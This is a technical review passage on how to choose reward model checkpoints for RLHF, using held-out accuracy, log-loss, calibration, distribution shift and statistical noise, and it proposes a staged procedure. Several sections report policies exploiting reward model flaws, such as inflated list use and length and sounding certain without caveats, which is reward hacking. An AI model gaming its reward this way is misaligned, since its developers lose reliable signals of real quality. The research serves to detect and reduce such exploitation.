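| Tülu base, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
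| The same, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu base, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and did best in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO training with them barely improved the policy from its starting score of 54.1 on the PPO tasks. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should be built from the same fine-tuned model, and that developers should copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

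They do not establish why the shared base matters so much. PPO implementations often initialize the value function from the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues did, so a mismatched reward model might also give PPO a poor starting point for predicting rewards. Best-of-n sampling has no value function, which would explain why it was unaffected. Checkpoints from one run all share a base model, so this problem can't distort comparisons between them.

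Within the first group, the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 ranged over 19 points, but the policies all finished within 1.2 points of one another. Some of these reward models differed only in how many epochs they had trained for, so choosing between them is close to choosing between checkpoints.

| Reward model settings | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu SFT base, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 55.6 | 60.7 |
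| | 3 | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Tülu SFT base, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| | 3 | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| Tülu RL base, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶, more data | 1 | 64.8 | 59.9 |
| | 2 | 68.7 | 59.8 |

Extra epochs lowered the reward model's benchmark score by 5.8 points in one case and raised it by 3.9 in another, while the policies' scores changed by half a point or less. Those policy changes could be noise, since two other reward models with identical listed settings produced policies whose scores differed by 0.8 points.

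For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best policy from any point in training and any of several PPO settings, which hides any later overoptimization. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps might see larger differences between the same reward models.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar pattern in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Their reward models scored higher on reward model benchmarks when they made the models larger or trained them on more data. After PPO, policies trained with these better reward models did much better on grade-school mathematics, but showed little or no improvement on the other evaluations.

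### A score based on margins

Ties, one of the six parts of RewardBench 2, uses the size of the margins as well as their sign. Each of its 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several equally good answers. The score depends on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one, and on whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

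If a reward model gives red 5, green 4.5 and brown 2, it passes both tests, because the gap of 2.5 between green and brown is larger than the spread of 0.5 between red and green. If it gives red 9 instead, the ranking is still right, but the spread grows to 4.5, so it fails the second test. A policy trained with these rewards would learn to answer "red" far more strongly than to avoid "brown".

Multiplying all the rewards by ten would change neither result. An extremely overconfident reward model can therefore get a perfect Ties score, so the score cannot replace log-loss or the Brier score as a test of probabilities.

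The Ties score was among the weaker predictors of best-of-16 results, as expected, because best-of-n sampling does not use margins. Malik and colleagues do not report its correlation with the PPO results. Their tables give Ties scores between 31.1 and 62.8 for six of the nine reward models in the first group, and higher scores did not lead to better policies. The best policy overall came from a reward model with a Ties score of 40.3.

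### Restricted range

Correlations shrink when all the candidates are similar, an effect known as restricted range. Suppose a score has a correlation of r with policy quality across a broad set of reward models. In a narrower set, the standard deviation of the score is only a fraction u of what it was. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrower set is

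r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.87 and u = 1/4, the correlation drops to 0.40 because the differences the score measures are now small compared with everything else that affects the policy. The score itself is as valid as before. If the true correlation is 0.40 and a researcher tests nine reward models, the measured correlation will be negative about 15% of the time.

The PPO results of Malik and colleagues show how much depends on which reward models are included.

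| Reward models included | Correlation of RewardBench 2 with PPO results |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.72 |
| All except the three trained on reversed labels | −0.72 |
| The 12 with a Tülu base and matching prompts | 0.88 |
| The same 12 without those trained on reversed labels | −0.26 |

The −0.72 is mostly due to the Llama-based reward models, which have the highest benchmark scores but poor PPO results. The last two rows avoid that problem. Removing three bad reward models reduces the standard deviation of the benchmark score to 31% of its former value, so the formula predicts that a correlation of 0.88 will fall to 0.51. The actual correlation is −0.26. Chance could explain some of the difference, but the relation probably also levels off. Once a reward model is good enough, the policy scores about 60 whichever one the developer uses.

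How the reward models in a comparison were selected may also reverse the relation. Frick and colleagues chose theirs from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Some reward models get there because they are good and others because their developers tuned them to the benchmark, so the highest scores among them may be a sign of tuning. Malik and colleagues found some evidence of this. They compared scores on the two versions of the benchmark and found less agreement for other developers' reward models than for their own.

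Restricted range also weakens the correlation with best-of-n results, but less severely. Among the same nine strong reward models, RewardBench 2 scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with best-of-16 results, although this falls to 0.35 without the weakest model.

Late checkpoints from one run usually cover an even narrower range, so a high correlation across many public reward models is little help in choosing between those checkpoints. However, a correlation near zero among strong candidates does not mean that a developer can ignore a large drop in accuracy. Both cautions also apply to log-loss. The five reward models of Coste and colleagues were a particularly hard test for log-loss because they differed only in their random seed.

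### Six reward models for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the lowest correlations between accuracy and PPO results. The benchmark tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met criteria derived from the user's stated needs and another designed not to meet those criteria. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for general quality.

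They used six public reward models to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, with PPO. A larger language model then judged how well the policies' answers met each user's criteria. The table gives the rank correlation between these judgments and the reward models' accuracy on the new benchmark and two earlier ones.

| Benchmark used to measure accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
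| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

With six reward models, a random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The result also depends heavily on InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, which was the least accurate on the new benchmark but produced the second-best policy. Without it, the correlation for PPO rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Ma and colleagues calculate narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these account for the number of questions, not the small number of reward models.

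The PPO runs also look unstable. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, and one policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.02 on questions about society, where the untrained model scored 0.14. Two of the six policies ended with a lower average than the untrained model. These scores may depend more on which runs collapsed than on how well each reward model predicted the users' preferences.

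### Tests of per-pair log-loss and the Brier score

No published study appears to compare per-pair log-loss or Brier scores with accuracy as predictors of how well language models perform after online reinforcement learning. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) criticizes reward model benchmarks for ignoring calibration and suggests that this may partly explain why their scores are only weakly related to policy quality. That remains a hypothesis, and the one direct test of calibration error, by Wen and colleagues, found almost no relation between it and policy quality.

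Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their reward is the estimated probability that a single answer to a mathematics problem is correct, so it involves no preference pairs. They built two versions on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One used an extra output layer trained for making decisions. The other used the standard method, which takes the probabilities that the language model assigned to the possible verdicts. They calibrated both the same way on 1,024 labelled answers.

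They then trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with each reward. They used Dr. GRPO, which preserves the scale of the rewards, so the size of the probabilities affected the updates. On the policy's own answers, the decision-based reward had a Brier score of 0.077 and an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.106 and 0.141 for the standard method. Training with the decision-based reward raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the correct answers gave 76.9%, while random rewards added only 0.65 points.

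This shows that a learned reward with a good Brier score can train a policy about as well as the correct answers can, but not that the better Brier score was the reason. Agnihotri and Kapoor predicted that the decision-based reward would train a better policy than the standard method, but they list the hypothesis containing this prediction as only partly supported. The decision-based reward also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often at every level of difficulty, so any advantage might come from better ranking instead of better probabilities.

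The reward was less reliable on problems that the original policy usually failed. It gave answers to those problems an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Training on those problems alone still improved the policy's MATH500 score by 1.9 points, to 74.1%. Training on the correct answers gave 75.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

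## Do held-out scores still apply once the policy has changed?

Accuracy, log-loss, the Brier score and ECE are all averages over a fixed set of held-out pairs, so each response counts only in proportion to how often it appears there. Optimization changes how often the policy writes each response, which creates a mismatch with the held-out set called distribution shift. By the end of training, the policy may mostly write responses that are rare in the held-out set, and a good average is weak evidence of how well the reward model scores them.

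### How far optimization moves the policy

Best-of-n sampling shows the size of the problem. Let u again be a response's position in the reward model's ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The kept response has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so its average position is

∫ u × n uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1), with u running from 0 to 1.

For n = 64, the kept response's expected quantile by reward is 64/65, or 0.985, so it typically lies in about the top 1.5%. Among 10,000 random pairs of the policy's responses, about two would have both responses in that range.

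A developer could try to correct for this by importance weighting, which multiplies each held-out pair's contribution by how much more likely the optimized policy is to produce that pair. For two independent best-of-64 responses at positions u and v, the weight is 64u⁶³ × 64v⁶³. Dividing the number of pairs by the average squared weight gives roughly the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative. The average squared weight is (64²/127)², or about 1,040, so 1,000 reweighted pairs are about as informative as one equally weighted pair. This applies to log-loss as much as to accuracy.

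Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from the reference policy than best-of-n sampling does. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 from the reference policy. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized against an early reward model until its scores became anti-correlated with human preference, one of their policies reached a KL divergence of 250, which best-of-n sampling could match only if n had more than 100 digits.

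Their later reward models were still useful on moderately optimized policies, agreeing with labelers on 62% of pairs of summaries from policies trained with human feedback. ROUGE, a word-overlap score, agreed with labelers on only about 50% of pairs from the optimized policies, compared with about 57% of pairs from the supervised ones.

### A calibrated reward model at high rewards

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reward models' margins work as probabilities. Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's language models and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers plotted accuracy on held-out pairs against the margin and compared the curve with the logistic function. Reward models trained and tested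 only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained and tested on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, ranking more pairs correctly than their margins implied.

Bai and colleagues took this as a reason to trust the rewards during reinforcement learning, at least for responses like those in the training data. But they found the reward models less reliable at high rewards. Among pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They give three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar rewards. The third would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model, which should be right less often when the two rewards are close. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that calibration has worsened. To test calibration, a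 developer would have to compare accuracy with the average predicted probability on the same pairs.

The same decline appears across data from successively better policies. The final reward model ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly when the responses came from the initial models, 70% when they came from best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16), and 67% when they came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. This reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, so one trained only on responses from the initial models might have done worse on those from the reinforcement learning policies.

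Crowdworkers also compared versions of the policy saved during training. Their votes showed improvement, but much less than the rewards predicted. A large part of the gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used to calculate the average reward. Some of it remained when Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' own conversations, and when they counted only which response the reward model preferred, not by how much. This suggests that temperature scaling would not have fixed the problem, although counting every preference as a certain win can also exaggerate a policy's lead.

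Their remedy was to update the reward model about once a week. They used the current policies to collect new comparisons, because a policy trained to earn high rewards writes the kind of response that the old data lack. They then added these comparisons to the old data and trained new reward models and policies. In a controlled test, they compared two data sets of about 44,000 comparisons each, one from the initial models only and one drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. Since the two data sets were about the same size, the gain did not depend on having more comparisons.

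The shift can also differ between kinds of prompt. In an earlier run, the policy's harmlessness rewards reached the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while its helpfulness rewards stayed well within the range. The early policies had learned to answer even mildly sensitive questions with exaggerated advice, such as telling users to seek therapy. A single average over both kinds of held-out pair would not have shown that the reward model was working closer to the limits of its data on harmlessness.

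### Reward models that agree until optimization

Two reward models with the same held-out accuracy may still give different scores to the responses that optimization favours. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with T5, a family of language models from Google. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. On summarization and on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the standard deviation in accuracy among the 25 was at most 0.8 percentage points.

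Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses in best-of-16 sampling more than half the time. The other reward models gave the chosen response a clearly lower reward than the model that picked it did, which suggests that the models weren't just choosing between equally good responses. Larger reward models had the same problem. During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, most of all with a weak KL penalty.

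Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, but each also gave overly high scores to the responses the others selected. Checkpoints from one run have even more in common, so agreement between two of them is poor evidence that either is right.

Bai and colleagues used disagreement between two reward models as a warning sign. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of them. The two models gave similar average rewards for about the first 150,000 training samples, but then the one used for training gave higher rewards than the other. This check needs no new labels, but it can't detect errors that both reward models share.

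Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After optimization, about half of the policy's responses were lists, even when the reward was the average of five reward models with different pretraining. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that all five models share, but it still helped on the whole. In best-of-64 summarization with the largest reward models averaged, it raised the win rate over the unoptimized policy from 85% to 90%, measured with a still larger reward model trained on the same data.

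### New prompts and new responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured both accuracy and calibration under distribution shift. They tested an OpenAssistant reward model on summaries and machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
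|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses hurt the model much more than translating the prompts did. If the model was overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by almost seven points but, under that assumption, lowered average confidence only from about 87% to 86%.

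In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy again fell faster than confidence. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and the ECE was lower than on the original text. A low ECE on unfamiliar responses can therefore mean the model has stopped distinguishing between them. The preference labels may also be invalid for heavily scrambled text.

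Stiennon and colleagues' reward models, trained on Reddit posts, also did well on new prompts when applied to summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). Policy optimization, however, keeps the prompts and changes the responses, and in LeVine and colleagues' experiment, shifts in responses did more damage than shifts in prompts. They produced those shifts by translation and random word changes, which, unlike optimization, don't favor responses that the reward model overrates.

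A reward model's accuracy depends on more than the similarity between its training data and the test responses. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested on UltraFeedback. By the paper's measure, the SHP data set had the strongest connection to the test responses, but training on UltraFeedback's own pairs gave the best accuracy because it also produced much larger margins.

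### Errors among the best responses

The position of an error in the ranking can matter more than its size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse this for KL-regularized training. They assume that the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the learned reward assigns the same values to different responses. If t(u) is the true reward of a response with learned reward u, then the optimal policy for the learned reward has

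average true reward = ∫ t(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The exponential weights high learned rewards far more than low ones. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β, so every such reward model moves the policy equally far.

At β = 0.05, the KL divergence is 2.0, about the same as for best-of-19 sampling. The average true reward is 0.95 with a perfect reward model and with one that ranks the worst 30% of responses in reverse order, but only 0.75 with one that ranks the best 30% in reverse. With this last model, the true reward peaks at 0.78 as the penalty weakens to a β of about 0.11, then falls towards 0.70.

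Both faulty reward models rank 91% of random pairs correctly. If labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the two models also have the same log-loss, Brier score and ECE, because each pair that one model misranks among the best responses matches a pair that the other misranks among the worst, with the same true and learned margins. A developer therefore couldn't choose between them using any score that averages over random pairs in this way.

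Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on rewards built from rubrics. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that another language model judges a response to meet. To refine the rubrics, they asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished one good response from another. They measured accuracy on pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, the initial policy, and on pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the gold standard. The last column shows how often the trained policy's answers to health questions beat those of Qwen3-8B.

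| Responses used to refine the rubrics | Accuracy, initial policy | Accuracy, stronger model | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| One pair from a good model | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| One pair from a better model | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs from a better model | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% |

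The accuracies below 50% are not necessarily worse than chance, because rubrics often produce ties, which count as errors. The five versions differ by under four points on the initial policy's responses but by almost nine on the stronger model's. Of the two rubrics refined with a single pair, the one that trained the worse policy scored higher on the initial policy's responses, though by less than the sampling error. Accuracy on the stronger model's responses does not perfectly predict policy quality either, since the best policy came from the rubrics with the second-highest score. These rewards are not Bradley-Terry models, so the results may not apply to reward model checkpoints.

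A test set can also target the faults a policy might exploit. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each containing a sound response and one that only looks sound. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers for 784 of the pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each of these answers to introduce one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from the earlier benchmark LLMBar.

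Eight public reward models scored the sound response higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but accuracy was sometimes far lower on a single kind of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B averaged 74% and made no mistakes in one category of broken reasoning, but its accuracy was only 21% when the flawed response was merely missing appropriate caveats. A policy trained against it could earn a higher reward by sounding more certain. Liu and colleagues did not train policies to check this, and they report only accuracy, which doesn't show how large the margins were when the models were wrong. A language model also wrote the flawed responses on instruction, so an optimized policy might produce different flaws.

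### Do proper scores suffer less from the shift?

A strictly proper score is best on average when the reward model predicts the true probabilities, but this guarantee covers only the pairs in the test. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why it doesn't extend to a new policy. If a reward model could represent the true reward exactly, then with unlimited data the model with the lowest log-loss would do so, and it would be best for every policy whose responses the data cover. Real reward models can't, so the one with the lowest log-loss on the reference policy's responses is the best compromise for those responses, and a different model is usually best for a later policy.

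One proposed response to a changed policy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, with importance weights that favour the current policy's responses. With a Pythia-1B policy, this method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 63% to 74%, according to a gold reward model. But to keep the weights from varying too much, the method raises each one to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.01. It also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%, so the reweighting probably accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

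Log-loss has one real advantage over accuracy, which is that it is sensitive to confident errors. Suppose a checkpoint ranks 70% of ordinary pairs correctly with margins of 0.85, but scores one response in 1,000 so high that this response beats any other by a margin of 10. Labelers always reject this response. A set of 2,000 random pairs contains it about four times. Compared with a checkpoint that ranks those four pairs correctly with ordinary margins, the error changes the scores as follows.

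| Score | Change caused by the error | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Brier score | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Log-loss | 0.019 | 0.009 |

Only log-loss changes by more than its standard error. If the overrated response is much rarer, however, the held-out set will probably not contain it, in which case no score can reflect the error. A few mislabeled pairs with large margins would raise log-loss by the same amount, so a developer would have to read the pairs with the highest loss to tell whether the cause was an overrated response or bad labels.

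Bai and colleagues found confident errors of this kind when they tested their reward model on comparisons written by people. It ranked 86% of the pairs correctly but was confidently wrong on three. In the worst case, it strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate explanation of how US presidential elections work to an honest admission of not knowing. Log-loss would have penalized the model heavily for that error. The ordinary held-out set was unlikely to include a similar pair, because language models had written all of its responses.

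None of these studies reports log-loss on preference pairs before and after optimization, so they don't test whether it holds up better than accuracy. Agnihotri and Kapoor made the closest measurement, tracking their reward's calibration on 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training. They had fitted the calibration on other models' answers and left it unchanged. Over 100 training steps, the gap between the average reward and the true share of correct answers stayed stable. They could check this easily because mathematics problems have known answers. For preferences, the same check would require people to label pairs from the policy as it changes.

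## How can a checkpoint be chosen with the evidence available?

No experiment has established which held-out score identifies the checkpoint that trains the best policy. A developer can still use scores that take little compute to remove weak checkpoints, then run the more compute-intensive tests on those that remain. How many checkpoints the scores can rule out depends on how small a difference they can detect.

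### How small a difference can a held-out set detect?

With 2,000 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or about 1.0 percentage point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) multiplies the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval, which here extends 2.0 points either way. The interval for the difference between two checkpoints tested on separate sets of this size extends 2.8 points either way. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

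Scoring both checkpoints on the same pairs gives a more precise comparison. Suppose they disagree on 160 of 2,000 pairs, or 8%. Exactly one checkpoint is right on each of those 160 pairs, and the other 1,840 don't affect the difference in accuracy. The standard error of that difference is about √(0.08 / 2,000), or 0.63 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 1.2 points either way. To lead by more than that, a checkpoint would have to be right on at least 93 of the 160 disputed pairs.

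Even this may be too coarse for neighbouring checkpoints, whose accuracies probably differ by less than about one percentage point. At the same rate of disagreement, a developer would need about 25,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a percentage point.

These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but many data sets contain several pairs per prompt. If 2,000 pairs come from 200 prompts, ten per prompt, and a checkpoint's successes on pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of its accuracy grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1.4. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error corrected for this grouping was three times the uncorrected one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired comparisons on grouped data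 to more than two models.

### Comparing log-loss pair by pair

The same method works for log-loss. The developer subtracts one checkpoint's loss from the other's on every pair, averages the differences, and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs to get the standard error. For recalibrated log-loss, the developer first fits a temperature for each checkpoint. The same standard error is still approximately right, because the fitted temperature minimizes the loss and small errors in it barely change the loss.

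A few confident errors can decide which checkpoint has the lower average log-loss. Suppose the differences in log-loss between checkpoints D and E average zero on 1,990 of 2,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On the other ten pairs, both checkpoints rank the responses wrongly, but E's margins are larger by 4, which makes its loss about 4 higher on each. E's average loss is then 0.020 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.033. Those ten pairs account for the whole difference and almost 90% of the variance. If their labels are wrong, E is no worse than D, so the developer should check those labels before trusting the result.

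### Why the best of many checkpoints looks better than it is

The checkpoint with the highest measured score usually owes part of its lead to luck. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains this with Jensen's inequality: the expected value of the highest of several estimates is at least as high as the highest of their expected values. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for normally distributed scores,

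expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. For ten checkpoints, κ is 1.54.

If any two checkpoints disagree on 8% of 2,000 pairs, each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of about 0.45 points. Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Then the measured accuracies have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.54 points, and true differences account for 31% of their variance (h² = 0.31). On average, the checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy among ten is 0.83 points above the group's mean, but its true accuracy is only 0.26 points above it. Even if all ten were equally good, the gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracies would average 1.4 points.

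*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested checkpoint selection in 75 training runs of language models. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half of the test questions beat the run's final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did 0.76 points worse than the final one. These were not reward models, so the result is only a caution here, but it does show that a selection rule needs to be compared with keeping the last checkpoint.

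Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is still sensible when all the scores are equally noisy, but it is a mistake to report that score as the checkpoint's true quality. A developer can avoid this by measuring the chosen checkpoint on fresh pairs. Without fresh pairs, the method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a valid confidence interval for the chosen checkpoint's true quality, even though checkpoints' scores are correlated.

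### AgentOmnia's five measures

In *AgentOmnia*, Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2026) say that accuracy is not enough for selecting a reward model because it can hide errors that matter during optimization. Their team at Huawei Cloud uses a version of GRPO to train language models to carry out long tasks with software tools. The reward model is a language model that judges whether an attempt meets each item on a rubric. They compare its judgements with gold judgements on groups of attempts at the same task, using five measures, each with a maximum of 1.

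Rubric reliability is a weighted harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on basic items, such as correct formatting, and its accuracy on advanced items, such as complex procedures. With accuracies a and b and equal weights, it is 2ab/(a + b). A judge that is right on 95% of basic items and 60% of advanced ones scores 0.74. If 80% of the items are basic, its ordinary accuracy is 88%, which hides its weakness on advanced items.

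Rank agreement uses a statistic called Kendall's tau-b. In each group, let C be the number of pairs that the reward model and the gold standard order the same way and D the number they order differently. Let T₁ be the number of pairs tied only in the gold rewards and T₂ the number tied only in the learned ones. Then

τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)),

rank agreement = (1 + average τ) / 2.

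Without ties, this is the average pairwise accuracy within groups, so it differs from ordinary accuracy mainly in which responses it compares.

Advantage direction measures how often the advantage has the right sign. Let FPR be the share of responses with a negative gold advantage that get a positive learned one, and FNR the share with the opposite error. With a weight λ between 0 and 1,

direction = 1 / (λ/(1 − FPR) + (1 − λ)/(1 − FNR)).

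Advantage magnitude compares the sizes of the advantages,

magnitude = 1 − average of (learned advantage − gold advantage)² / variance of gold advantages,

with negative values set to zero. GRPO's advantages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every group whose rewards differ. Expanding the square then gives 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the average correlation between learned and gold rewards within groups. This measure is therefore a rescaled Pearson correlation, which predicted policy quality about as well as accuracy did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

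Repeatability is 1 minus four times the average variance of the rewards when a reward model scores the same attempt repeatedly. The factor of four puts repeatability on a scale from 0 to 1, because rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. A standard reward model gives the same attempt the same reward every time, so repeatability can't distinguish its checkpoints.

Jiang and colleagues combine the measures in a weighted sum but also set a minimum for each, so that a high score on one can't make up for a failure on another.

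The direction and magnitude measures detect errors that accuracy misses. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2 and learned rewards of 0, 1.5 and 10, rank agreement is perfect, but direction is 0.67 (with λ = 1/2) and magnitude is 0.57.

However, both measures require a gold reward for every response in a group, which separate human comparisons don't provide. A developer would have to use a stronger judge or collect enough comparisons within each group to estimate the rewards.

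Jiang and colleagues do not report a comparison between policies trained with reward models chosen by these measures and policies trained with reward models chosen by accuracy. Their full method raised the share of tasks completed on a difficult benchmark from 9.2% to 37.1%, but that gain also reflects new training data, fine-tuning and a new curriculum. They converted rewards to 0 or 1 in these experiments. In a group containing both values, an attempt's advantage is positive exactly when its reward is 1, so the direction measure mostly counts wrong pass or fail verdicts.

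Ono and colleagues provide the closest experimental support for measuring how often advantages have the wrong sign. When they trained a Pythia-1B policy with ordinary Dr. GRPO, the share of wrong-sign advantages grew during training. With their reweighting method, the share stayed much lower, and the win rate against human-written summaries was 60%, compared with 21% for ordinary Dr. GRPO. But they changed how the policy learned from one reward model, so their results don't show that developers should select reward models by this measure.

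### A staged procedure

The procedure below starts with the cheapest tests. No study has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for its steps varies.

| Step | New data needed | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Drop checkpoints with clearly lower accuracy | None | Experiments with optimized policies |
| Compare recalibrated log-loss on the current policy's responses | Human comparisons | Theory alone for preferring this score in reward models; some experiments for the choice of responses |
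| Inspect margins and reward variance | Unlabeled responses | Theory, and small experiments with mixed results |
| Run best-of-n sampling against an independent judge | Judgements of selected responses | Gold-reward experiments |
| Train short policies with the last two or three | Judgements of each policy | Direct measurement, but little evidence on how short a run can be |

Accuracy is useful for a first cut because very inaccurate reward models lead to worse policies, as Malik and colleagues found with reversed labels. The cut should be cautious, because large differences in accuracy hardly mattered among their better reward models. If ten checkpoints are equally good, and every two disagree on 8% of 2,000 pairs, there is a 5% chance that the highest and lowest accuracies differ by more than 2.0 points. A developer could therefore drop checkpoints that score more than 2.0 points below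 the most accurate one. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly keeps policy checkpoints within an 80% confidence interval of the best on one reward, then picks among them with another.

The held-out pairs should reflect the developer's own use. Gehrmann argues that reward models depend on the applications and policies of the organization that built them, which makes general benchmarks less useful for comparing them.

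For the next comparison, the policy that the developer is about to train writes two responses to each of a few thousand prompts, and people choose between them. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the responses of the policy being trained predicted the gain in gold reward better than accuracy on other models' responses did. Ono and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses fell towards 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point. Some of the pairs should therefore come from best-of-n sampling, to include responses that the policy may write later.

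There are theoretical reasons to choose a checkpoint by recalibrated log-loss, but the experiments of Berta and colleagues support this only for classifiers. If the 95% interval for the paired difference between two checkpoints includes zero, the developer should keep both for the next step.

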